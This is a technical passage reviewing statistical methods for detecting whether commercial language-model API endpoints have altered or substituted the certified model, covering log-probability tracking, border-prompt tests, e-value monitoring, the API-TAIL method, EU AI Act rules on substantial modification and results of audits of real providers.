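| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Token-matching test | 0.670 | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The detection curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a comparison with an altered model gives a higher test statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. An area of 0.915 doesn't tell us what share of changes the test detects at a useful false-alarm rate. The figure is also an average over alterations that range from almost nothing to the destruction of the model, so a different mix would give a different figure.

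The 95% confidence intervals for log-probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap, so the averages alone don't show which is better. The difference is clearer for small changes. Log-probability tracking reached an area of 0.9 when pruning had removed 0.1% of the weights, while the algebra questions reached it at about 6% and the token-matching test at 50%. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

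The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and hourly sampling. One request an hour costs $0.14 a year, but at that rate collecting ten new responses takes ten hours. A verifier who wanted ten new responses every hour would pay only about $1.40 a year.

All three methods had trouble detecting low-rank fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to how little it moves the weights. In the smallest model, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one low-rank step, and it took 256 low-rank steps to move them about as far as one ordinary step. Low-rank fine-tuning trains an add-on that can change the weights in only a few directions, so at best it reproduces part of the full update. But the benchmark uses the same very low learning rate for both kinds of training. A provider that trained an add-on at a higher rate would move the weights further, which would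 probably make the change easier to detect.

TinyChange includes no quantized models or altered system prompts, which are two of the most likely changes to a commercial service, so the 0.915 does not directly measure detection of either.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

Most endpoints return only text. For these, Chauvin and colleagues developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It uses prompts for which the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities, so a tiny change in the model can change which one it outputs.

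Their theory measures how much one answer reveals about a small change in the weights. Suppose the weights move in a direction *h*, and a matrix *J* describes how the logits respond, so that the logit of token *i* shifts by δ<sub>i</sub> = (*Jh*)<sub>i</sub>. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is then

$$\text{SNR}^2=\frac{1}{T^2}\,h^{\top}J^{\top}\Sigma(p)\,J\,h=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{i\sim p}(\delta_i)}{T^2},\qquad \Sigma(p)=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}.$$

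The variance measures how unevenly the change shifts the logits, with each token weighted by its probability. It is zero if all logits shift by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities as they were. If only two tokens matter, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, and the gap between their logits changes by Δ, the formula becomes

$$\text{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2}{T^2}.$$

Lowering the temperature has two opposite effects. Dividing by *T*² amplifies the change, but if one token is ahead, its probability approaches 1 and *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks towards zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove that if a single token has the highest logit, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero as *T* approaches zero, because *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/*T*² grows. If two or more tokens tie exactly for the highest logit, the ratio grows without limit, except for the rare changes that shift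 all the tied tokens equally.

Suppose two tokens are tied at 50% each, and a small update raises one token's logit by 0.01. That token's probability rises to only 50.25% at temperature 1, but to 73% at temperature 0.01. By the formula from the number-picking example, the verifier would need about 630,000 answers from each model to detect the change at temperature 1, but only about 66 at temperature 0.01. The low temperature would not help without a tie. If the other token's logit started 0.1 higher, the same update would raise the first token's probability only from 0.005% to 0.012% at temperature 0.01.

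Exact ties should almost never occur, since logits can take any value. But Chauvin and colleagues found many prompts whose answers vary between runs at temperature zero, which they attribute to rounding and the numerical noise described above. The method therefore depends partly on the noise that makes other comparisons difficult. If a provider made its service fully deterministic, each prompt would always produce the same answer at temperature zero, and the verifier could either look for prompts with varied answers at a slightly higher temperature or check whether the fixed answers had changed.

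To find suitable prompts, the verifier sends very short prompts, usually a single token, at temperature zero. It tries each one up to three times and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If two tokens are equally likely, the verifier will see both within three answers 75% of the time. In the laboratory, between 105 and 1,182 of 20,000 prompts per model were suitable. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one such prompt on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints. The prompts are specific to a model, so the verifier may have to search again after the model changes.

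The simplest test records which tokens the service gives in response to a chosen prompt at the start, and raises an alarm if a new token appears or an old one goes missing. Suppose the model is equally likely to answer with either of two tokens, the reference sample contains 50 answers, and a later change makes the model always choose one of the two. The test would miss the change only if all 50 reference answers were that token, which is practically impossible. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the model hasn't changed, three new answers will still all be the same 25% of the time, so the other token will seem to be missing. With six new answers, this happens about 3% of the time.

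Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine models, using an extended version of TinyChange with still smaller alterations. They took three new answers to each of five prompts and averaged the total variation distances between the old and new answers. B3IT's area under the detection curve was 0.9, and its 15 requests an hour cost $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method, the token-matching test at temperature zero, reached 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 for $67 a year. B3IT's area was 0.87 when the change was a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

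Hourly testing would cost an average of $0.52 a year on the cheaper commercial endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, and the initial search and reference sample cost less than a cent. A verifier can therefore afford frequent testing, but this creates another problem.

### False alarms when a test runs every hour

An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 438 false alarms a year on a service that never changes (8,760 hours × 0.05). To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the verifier could lower the rate for each test to about 0.0006%. A permutation test with ten responses from each side can't reach this level, because its p-value can't fall below about 0.001%. This limit arises because there are 184,756 ways to split 20 responses into two groups of ten, and swapping the two groups gives the same difference.

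The problem also arises when a verifier keeps adding data to one test and checks the result each time. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), 37.6% of studies produced a false positive when researchers checked their data 100 times along the way. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied a common method for monitoring AI models that grade other models' answers. The method repeats a test at the 5% significance level on recent data after every new observation, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

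A verifier can instead use e-values, which let it check the evidence as often as it likes. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. The verifier calculates one for each new observation and multiplies them together. As *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains, if nothing has changed, the probability that this product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, the verifier raises the alarm when the product reaches 20.

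In the number-picking example, the certified model answers 7 exactly 40% of the time, and the verifier suspects that the rate has dropped to 30%. The verifier multiplies the product by 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for every 7 and by 0.7/0.6 ≈ 1.17 for every other answer. If the rate is still 40%, the average factor is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1.17 = 1, as required. If the rate has dropped to 30%, the product typically grows by about 2.2% per answer and reaches 20 after roughly 140 answers.

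*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that a test that is valid at every stopping point can't be more powerful at a given sample size than the best test with that size fixed in advance, and is usually less powerful. A long period without change can also delay detection of a later change. After 1,000 answers from the unchanged model, the product in the example would typically have fallen to about 10<sup>−10</sup>. If the rate then dropped to 30%, the alarm would take about 1,200 further answers. The verifier can restart the product at intervals, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the verifier needs a stricter threshold to keep the same overall guarantee.

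The guarantee also depends on how the data behave. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied such detectors to real forecasting data, and they raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends running the exact software on data known to be clean and counting the alarms. Server load could cause similar trouble. If a verifier collected its reference responses at night and the new ones during the day, different batch sizes could produce a real difference in the numbers even if the provider had changed nothing.

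*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses e-values. Each check sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and compares the answers with a baseline. In laboratory trials with hourly checks, the first check after a change detected a switch to a different model family, a newer version, 8-bit weights or different serving software. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests. The system needs far more requests than B3IT, but it can keep using the same prompts after the model changes.

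Chauvin and colleagues used much stricter alarm rules in their commercial tests than in the laboratory. In log-probability tracking, they compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the 24 before it. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A value of 1 means that the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The method still flagged dozens of changes, but a single step of fine-tuning would be very unlikely to set off this alarm.

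In the B3IT experiments, a change counted only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. This rule filters out random jumps, but it also excludes cases where a provider switches to a cheaper model only for a weekend or during busy hours.

### How much sensitivity a verifier needs

A more sensitive test also detects more changes that an auditor may not care about. Log-probability tracking can react to new processors or serving software as well as to new weights, and it doesn't show which of them changed. Chauvin and colleagues don't regard this as a serious fault, because any systematic change in the outputs can affect users and should, in their view, be disclosed. An auditor that permits only one configuration would agree. But if the certificate allows the provider to change its hardware, the auditor could wrongly accuse the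 provider of changing the model.

TinyChange doesn't measure the effect of switching hardware or software, because its unchanged models ran on the same kind throughout and only the surrounding requests varied. If a provider moves traffic between different processors, its log probabilities will be noisier, and the verifier will need a higher threshold to avoid flagging an unchanged model. The verifier would then miss some of the very small changes detected in the laboratory. A test with a built-in tolerance has the same trade-off between false alarms and missed changes.

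A hardware change can matter to users even if it is called "permitted". In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, accuracy varied between set-ups even though the weights were identical. An auditor who measured accuracy on one set-up should therefore expect somewhat different results on another, though the experiments don't show that one processor makes the model systematically worse.

Zhang and colleagues designed IRIS to ignore changes in temperature, which don't alter the model's logits. They show that the number of answers needed to detect a temperature change grows with the inverse square of the change in 1/*T*, so detecting a small change takes many answers. An auditor needs a different test if the audit's findings depend on the temperature, for example because the model gives dangerous answers more often when its choices are more random.

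As with AuthPrint's prediction error, the size of an alarm doesn't show how much the change matters. Chauvin and colleagues therefore suggest using log-probability tracking as a cheap first check that prompts a closer investigation. An auditor could pay a few cents a year to monitor an endpoint and repeat the expensive tests for bias or dangerous capabilities only after an alarm.

The auditor also has to decide what to do with the old baseline. Stability Monitor replaces it with the latest measurements after each alarm so that it can detect the next change. The absence of further alarms then shows only that the service still matches the changed model, which perhaps nobody has audited. The rule that Chauvin and colleagues used for commercial services compares each day with the day before, so its baseline moves every day. If a provider moved its traffic to another model over several weeks,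 the change on any one day might be too small to raise an alarm. An auditor can guard against this by keeping the responses from certification and also comparing new responses with them.

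## Experiments on telling forbidden changes from permitted ones

Most output tests check for any difference between a service and a reference. Zhu and colleagues, for example, count quantization, fine-tuning, an added prompt and a full replacement as deviations. That suits a certificate that permits only one configuration. But honest providers rarely run a published model exactly as the auditor did. They choose their own default temperature, numerical precision and software, and some add a system prompt or a penalty on repeated words, usually without documenting it. With enough answers, a test for any difference will flag all these changes, so an alarm gives little evidence of substitution.

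An auditor who wants to allow such variation needs a different null hypothesis. If *C* is the set of permitted configurations, *P<sub>c</sub>* the output distribution under configuration *c*, and *Q* that of the deployed model, the two hypotheses are

$$\text{any difference: } Q=P,\qquad\text{permitted set: } Q=P_c\ \text{ for some } c\in C.$$

When several configurations are permitted, the hypothesis that the provider is honest is a composite null hypothesis. The verifier doesn't know which configuration the provider uses, so to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, a test must flag an honest provider at most 5% of the time under every permitted configuration.

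This makes real deviations harder to detect. Suppose the permitted settings in the number-picking example produce 7 in 36% to 43% of answers. A deployed model that answers 7 in 30% of cases is six percentage points from the nearest permitted rate instead of ten, so the verifier needs about 960 answers from each side instead of 350. A substitute that answers 7 in 38% of cases is within the permitted range, so it passes no matter how many answers the verifier collects.

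### How much the software alone can change

An inference engine is the program that loads a model's weights and generates text with them. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 such engines and measured how much the choice of engine matters. They ran five open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on five popular engines and a reference library. They kept the weights, prompts, 16-bit precision and processor the same, set the temperature to zero, and had the engines handle one request at a time.

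The largest gap was on a set of school maths problems. A small DeepSeek reasoning model solved 78.5% of them on the reference library and 61.9% on an engine called Ollama, a difference of 16.6 percentage points. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst software was about 3.3 points.

Pape and colleagues then removed suspected causes one at a time. The table shows some of the largest effects.

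| Cause | Model and engine | Change in score after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| A default penalty on repeated words | DeepSeek on Ollama | +11.7 points in maths |
| An extra marker for the start of the text | Llama 3.1 8B on Ollama | +8.3 points in maths |
| The same extra marker | DeepSeek on LMDeploy | +4.7 points in maths |
| Reuse of stored calculations for repeated text | DeepSeek on Ollama | +3.5 points in science |
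| Arbitrary choice between exactly tied tokens | DeepSeek on LMDeploy | −3.5 points in science |

The first three rows show hidden defaults, which a provider can correct once it knows about them. The last two show the effects of methods that make the engine faster, and the direction of these effects varied between models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar effect within a single engine, where changing only the routine that calculates how tokens influence one another altered the text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

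An auditor therefore can't assume that a software change is harmless. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and the share that succeeded against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. If the auditor measured jailbreak resistance on one engine and the certificate permits all five, the finding may not hold on the other four. The auditor can either permit fewer engines or repeat the safety tests on each.

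The auditor also has to record the engine, which researchers often fail to do. Pape and colleagues identified 2,257 conference papers that ran open models locally and released no code, and only 36% of them named the software.

### Comparing a service with a whole set

In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) show how to test against a composite null when the verifier has to estimate the permitted distributions from samples. They vary the wording of a question rather than how a provider runs the model, but the statistical problem is the same.

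One example is a yes-or-no question about whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. Llama 3 8B answered yes about 87% of the time when the name was written "RA Fisher" and about 95% of the time when it was written "R.A. Fisher". With enough answers, an ordinary statistical test detects this difference, although most users would consider the two questions the same.

Acharyya and colleagues therefore list many equivalent wordings, such as "Professor" before the name or "worked as a" instead of "was a". They draw *m* of these, collect *r* answers to each, and calculate the share of yes answers, *p̂<sub>j</sub>*. They do the same for the question under test, which gives *p̂′*, and use the distance to the nearest permitted wording:

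$$T=\min_{j\le m}\,|\hat p_j-\hat p'|.$$

The test raises an alarm if *T* exceeds a threshold. If *m* is too small, the sample may miss part of the permitted range and cause false alarms. If *m* is too large, one of the estimates is more likely to land near *p̂′* by chance and hide a real difference. The method sets *m*, *r* and the threshold together, within a fixed budget of answers.

In the experiment, the dots rarely caused an alarm any more. The test still detected the change from "statistician" to "eugenicist", and with a large enough budget it also detected the change to "geneticist". But the smallest budget that guaranteed a false-alarm rate below 10% was two million answers, even though the question had only two possible replies. The guarantee also assumes that the permitted rates are spread evenly over their range, which they weren't in this example. The full experiment took about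 20 million answers and cost about $200 on the researchers' own copy of the model. A verifier paying commercial prices for long answers would need a cheaper approach.

### How API-TAIL works

*API-TAIL*, which the company TokenRhythm released in October 2026, relies on a difference between permitted changes and partial substitution. A new temperature or system prompt tends to shift all of a service's answers together, whereas partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged and adds a few that look odd.

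The verifier needs the weights of the certified model, but the service has to return only text. It sends 200 different prompts, one request each, and scores the answers with its own copy of the model. A token's surprisal *s<sub>t</sub>* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the certified model gives it. For each position, the verifier also calculates the average surprisal *H<sub>t</sub>* and the variance *σ<sub>t</sub>*² that the model's own choices would have at temperature *T*. The score of an answer is

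$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t\bigl(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\bigr)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

A score of 0 means the answer is as surprising as the model's answers usually are, and a score of 3 means it is three standard deviations more surprising.

Suppose that at each of 30 positions the certified model chooses a common token 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time. An answer with three rare tokens is typical and scores 0, while one with eight scores 3.04. If scores followed a bell curve, about 0.13% of the certified model's answers would score above 3, but in this example about 0.8% do. *API-TAIL* therefore sets its alarm threshold by simulation instead of from the bell curve.

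Before counting odd answers, the verifier corrects for temperature. If the provider runs the model hotter, so that the rare token appears 20% of the time, the average answer has six rare tokens and scores 1.8 at the original temperature. The verifier tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of all 200 scores closest to zero:

$$\hat T=\arg\min_T\Bigl|\sum_{r=1}^{200}z_r(T)\Bigr|.$$

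In the example, a temperature of about 1.58 makes the expected share of rare tokens 20%, and the average score returns to zero. Substituting a few answers changes the fitted temperature much less. In one experiment, replacing 10% of the answers raised it only from 0.50 to 0.57, so the substituted ones could still stand out.

The verifier then counts the answers that score above 3 at the fitted temperature. To decide how many are too many, it generates answers with its own copy under 16 to 19 permitted configurations. These include several temperatures, a default system prompt, lower-precision weights and penalties on repeated words. For each configuration, it simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the count that 95% of them don't exceed. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold:

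$$\tau=\max_{c\in C}\,q_{0.95}(K\mid c),$$

where *K* is the number of answers above 3. The verifier flags the service if *K* is larger than *τ*. Taking the maximum keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5% or less under every configuration in the set, but one unusual configuration can raise the threshold for every provider.

The temperature correction keeps this threshold low. Without it, the detection rate for the main substitute fell to zero in three of the four test settings. A standard maximum-likelihood fit found nearly the same temperatures but left more odd answers under some permitted penalties and prompts. In one setting, using that fit raised the threshold from 5 to 10 and cut the detection rate from 69% to 6%.

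### Results on honest services and on substitutes

The researchers tested API-TAIL on 26 commercial endpoints that they considered honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B. They used short answers of at most 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and longer ones of up to 400 tokens with each provider's default settings. The highest false-alarm rate on any endpoint was 6.9%, above the 5% target but below the 10% limit they had set in advance. The rate presumably exceeded the target because real providers use settings that none of the simulated configurations matched exactly.

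They judged honesty from the providers' documentation and a short check that the endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, so 6.9% is a false-alarm rate only if all 26 really were honest.

The 26 also exclude ten endpoints that used four-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. API-TAIL flagged one of these, an endpoint with a documented system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. One simulated system prompt in the permitted set evidently doesn't cover every prompt a provider might add.

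How often API-TAIL flags an honest endpoint can depend heavily on which configurations count as permitted. The developer's own Qwen endpoint penalizes words that have already appeared. When the researchers left penalties out of the permitted configurations, API-TAIL flagged this endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short answers. When they included penalties, it flagged no honest Qwen endpoint in more than 3.5% of short-answer audits.

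To measure detection, the researchers mixed answers from substitute models with answers from their own copy of the genuine model. The table gives the detection rate when a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests.

| Certified model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
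| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another relative | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | The same previous release, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a relative | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

With 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute. For short Qwen answers the threshold is 7, so at least 8 answers must score above 3 to trigger an alarm. A model from another family easily produces that many, but a close relative often writes text that is also likely under the certified model.

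Sending more requests usually improves detection. With 400 requests instead of 200, the detection rate for the previous release served by the outside provider rose from 33% to 62% for short answers and from 69% to 93% for long ones. But when the developer served that release with its default settings and long answers, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. Since API-TAIL often detected the same release from the outside provider, much of the difference is probably due to how each platform runs the model. An auditor can't rely on a pass in this setting to rule out that a provider has kept an old version in service.

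An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes of computing on one graphics processor.

### Why the token-matching test detected nothing here

Gao and colleagues reported a median detection rate of 77.4% for their token-matching test. An adapted version of that test detected 0% of the main substitutions in the API-TAIL experiments, but the two figures measure different things.

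| | Simulations by Gao and colleagues | Comparison in *API-TAIL* |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as honest | The model at full 32-bit precision | Any of 16 to 18 configurations |
| Share of answers that change | All | 10% |
| Answers from the service | 250: ten to each of 25 prompts | 200: two to each of 100 prompts |
| Maximum length | 50 tokens | 30 tokens |
| Detection rate | 77.4% (median) | 0% |

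The share of substituted answers has a particularly large effect on this test because its distance adds up squared differences in token probabilities. If a substitute *R* answers a share *r* of requests, every difference shrinks by the factor *r*, and therefore

$$\text{MMD}\bigl(P,\,(1-r)P+rR\bigr)=r^2\,\text{MMD}(P,R).$$

At 10% substitution, the distance is only 1% of what it would be if the substitute answered every request. But a permitted change of temperature affects every answer, so a threshold high enough to allow it would probably also allow a 10% substitution. The rank test by Zhu and colleagues also detected nothing under these conditions. A higher temperature makes less likely tokens more common throughout the batch, which affects the rank test much as a substitute would.

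The smaller number of answers per prompt can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also ran the token-matching test with ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens, as in the original, while permitting 11 configurations. It still detected neither of two substitutes, even when they answered 25% of requests. No experiment in *API-TAIL* replaces every answer while keeping the broad null hypothesis, so the separate effect of each difference is unknown.

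The studies also define detection differently. Gao and colleagues count an alarm on a lower-precision model as a success, while API-TAIL counts it as an error if that precision is in the permitted set. A verifier therefore needs to check which changes each study treated as permitted before comparing published detection rates. Fang and colleagues partly avoid the trade-off between catching forbidden changes and tolerating permitted ones by asking the model for obscure facts, because the answers depend little on the provider's settings.

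### Testing whether one behaviour has changed too much

An auditor may care less about a provider's configuration than about whether a particular behaviour has become worse. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) describes a test for this. The test requires a function that scores each answer between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the score distributions of the audited and deployed models is at most *ε*, a tolerance the auditor chooses.

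The test uses e-values, so the verifier can check the result after every batch. The certified and deployed models answer the same prompt, and their answers receive the scores *b* and *b′*. A small neural network *φ*, which learns only from earlier batches, tries to tell the two models' scores apart. The verifier multiplies its running total, which starts at 1, by

$$\frac{1+\varphi(b)-\varphi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

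The network's output always lies between −½ and ½, so this factor can't be negative. The distance between the models is defined as the largest average of *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b′*) that any permitted network can achieve. If this distance is at most *ε*, the average factor is at most (1 + *ε*)/*e<sup>ε</sup>*, which never exceeds 1. The total then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the alarm threshold of 20.

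Suppose the scores only record whether an answer is toxic, and the network gives −0.2 to toxic answers and 0.2 to others. Before the division by *e<sup>ε</sup>*, the factor is 1.4 if only the deployed model's answer is toxic, 0.6 if only the certified model's answer is toxic, and 1 otherwise. If the network's outputs can't go beyond ±0.2, a tolerance of 0.01 allows the toxic share to rise by 2.5 percentage points. If the share instead rises from 5% to 15%, and the two models' results are independent, the total typically reaches 20 after about 185 prompts. With zero tolerance, it would take about 115.

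Richter and colleagues first tested the method with the tolerance set to zero. They fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models on unsafe answers to remove their safety training, and saved each model at ten stages of the process. Even for the saved versions closest to the original, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% throughout 4,000 prompts.

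They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of tasks that were not chosen to make it toxic, such as translation and turning code into text. Toxicity rose in all five versions. The researchers set a strict tolerance of 0.0038, based on how far the original model's toxicity scores moved when they changed its temperature and other sampling settings. At this tolerance, the test flagged all five versions in every trial of 4,000 prompts. As they raised the tolerance towards a version's actual distance from the original, the detection rate fell, as it should.

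For translation, the tolerance was 0.0072, the shift caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. Replacing Llama 3 with Aya-23, a multilingual model, raised the average translation score from 0.17 to 0.30. The test detected the change in nearly all trials after only 100 prompts. It detects improvements as well as losses, so the auditor has to look at the scores to see which occurred.

Choosing the tolerance is harder than the example suggests, because the measured distance depends on the neural network and on how much data it learns from. For some models, the distance was still growing when the researchers had used their whole dataset. At two tolerance values, the test flagged one version in three of 24 trials even though its estimated distance was within the tolerance. Those results could be due to chance or to an error in the estimated distance.

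A pass covers only the behaviour that the auditor scored. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't designed to find backdoors, and that nobody yet has a reliable scoring function for some important behaviours, such as deception.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to pass a conformity assessment that checks them against the Act's requirements. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis published by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a change meets this definition if the initial assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

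These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

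The changes foreseen in the initial assessment resemble a set of permitted configurations. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment. A broad definition lets a provider make more changes without a new assessment, but if a verifier used an equally broad set for its output tests, forbidden changes would be harder to detect.

A statistical deviation in a system's outputs isn't enough to show a substantial modification. If a provider retrains the system within limits that the initial assessment covered, its outputs may change measurably without a new assessment being required. Whether other changes are substantial depends on their consequences. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page lists a change of operating system or software architecture among those that may affect compliance. An output test could detect such a change, but someone would still have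 to examine whether the system meets the requirements. CERRE treats replacing the underlying model with a newer version as a borderline case too, because whether it counts as substantial depends on what the initial assessment anticipated.

A change can also be forbidden without causing any deviation in the model's outputs. CERRE describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants and later uses it to judge employees for promotion. The retailer also adds new data and a video feature, but under the Act's definition an unforeseen change of purpose is enough by itself. If the retailer had left the model untouched, a test that repeated the auditor's original prompts would have found no deviation.

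Fixed prompts can also miss a problem that starts in another system. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and a second to raise the alarm if the patient gets worse afterwards. The second system adjusts its alarm level to the first one's risk estimate. If the first system's provider makes an update that it planned and declared in advance, the second system could become less reliable in practice, even though nobody has changed it and it would still give the same answers to the auditor's test cases.

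## What tests of commercial services have found

Researchers have used these tests on commercial services since 2024. The results can show only that a service's answers differ from a reference or from answers it gave earlier. The groups that developed the tests ran most of these audits. Two newer studies look at companies that resell access to other firms' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares three resellers with the official services. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines ten gateways.

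| Audit | Date | Services tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Summer 2024 | 31 endpoints for four Llama models | 11 flagged |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2025 | Four endpoints for three small open models | 2 flagged |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | June to December 2025 | 189 endpoints at ten providers | 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints |
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | September to December 2025 | 24 endpoints at three resellers | 11 matched a different model |
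| Chauvin and colleagues, border prompts | Early 2026 | 53 endpoints for 23 days | 8 flagged |
| Lin and colleagues | Published in 2026 | Ten gateways | 13% to 97% of answers recognised as GPT-5 |
| Fang and colleagues | 2026 | 28 endpoints at six resellers | 7 flagged |

The results don't form a trend, because each audit used a different test and a different standard of honesty.

### Open models at well-known providers

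In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the token-matching test to compare nine providers' Llama endpoints with the weights that Meta had published. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, and an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit weights. They repeated the test on ten samples and flagged endpoints that failed at least half the time. Perplexity failed on all four models, Amazon on three of four, Groq on two of four, Replicate on one of two and Fireworks on one of four. The 13 endpoints at Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI and Anyscale all passed.

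Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, the outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The cause could be a different sampling setting rather than a substituted model, because Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference answers even though the researchers had requested the same temperature.

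The passes are also hard to interpret. Together AI was one of only two providers that disclosed a change likely to affect outputs, in its case quantization, yet its endpoints passed every test. The audit had to compare characters instead of tokens, which makes quantization much harder to detect. (One of the paper's authors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

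Some endpoints passed on one kind of prompt and failed on another. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B passed with Wikipedia prompts but failed with coding tasks and general instructions. The researchers tested the two 70B models only with Wikipedia prompts, so they may have missed deviations that other prompts would have revealed.

A year later, Zhu and colleagues reported results from their rank test for four commercial endpoints. The test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita, compared with 9% for the researchers' own copy on a different processor. They counted an endpoint as deviating only if the test flagged it in more than 50% of trials, so Gemma 2 9B at Nebius passed with 31% and Mistral 7B at Hugging Face passed with 19%. The test flagged their own copies of those two models in only 6% of trials, so these two endpoints may have differed slightly too.

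### Changes over time

Chauvin and colleagues ran the largest field study with log-probability tracking. They collected 1.7 million responses from 189 endpoints, equivalent to monitoring one endpoint for 42.8 years. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

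Published weights don't guarantee that a service stays the same. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published weights. Such models made up most of the sample, but that only partly explains the difference, since providers other than OpenAI, xAI and Azure accounted for 74% of the monitoring time and 92% of the changes.

The changes were probably of several kinds. On one endpoint at Chutes, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text. On an endpoint for DeepSeek R1 at Crusoe, a different token became the most likely one. Two changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been fewer than 37 separate events. But the alarm rule ignored small shifts, so the study probably missed many minor changes.

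In June and July 2025, the researchers asked several providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed or denied a specific change.

Monitoring OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through the gateway OpenRouter also became more expensive during the study. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output per request there, although one-token requests still worked on its own service. Chauvin and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI meant to prevent monitoring.

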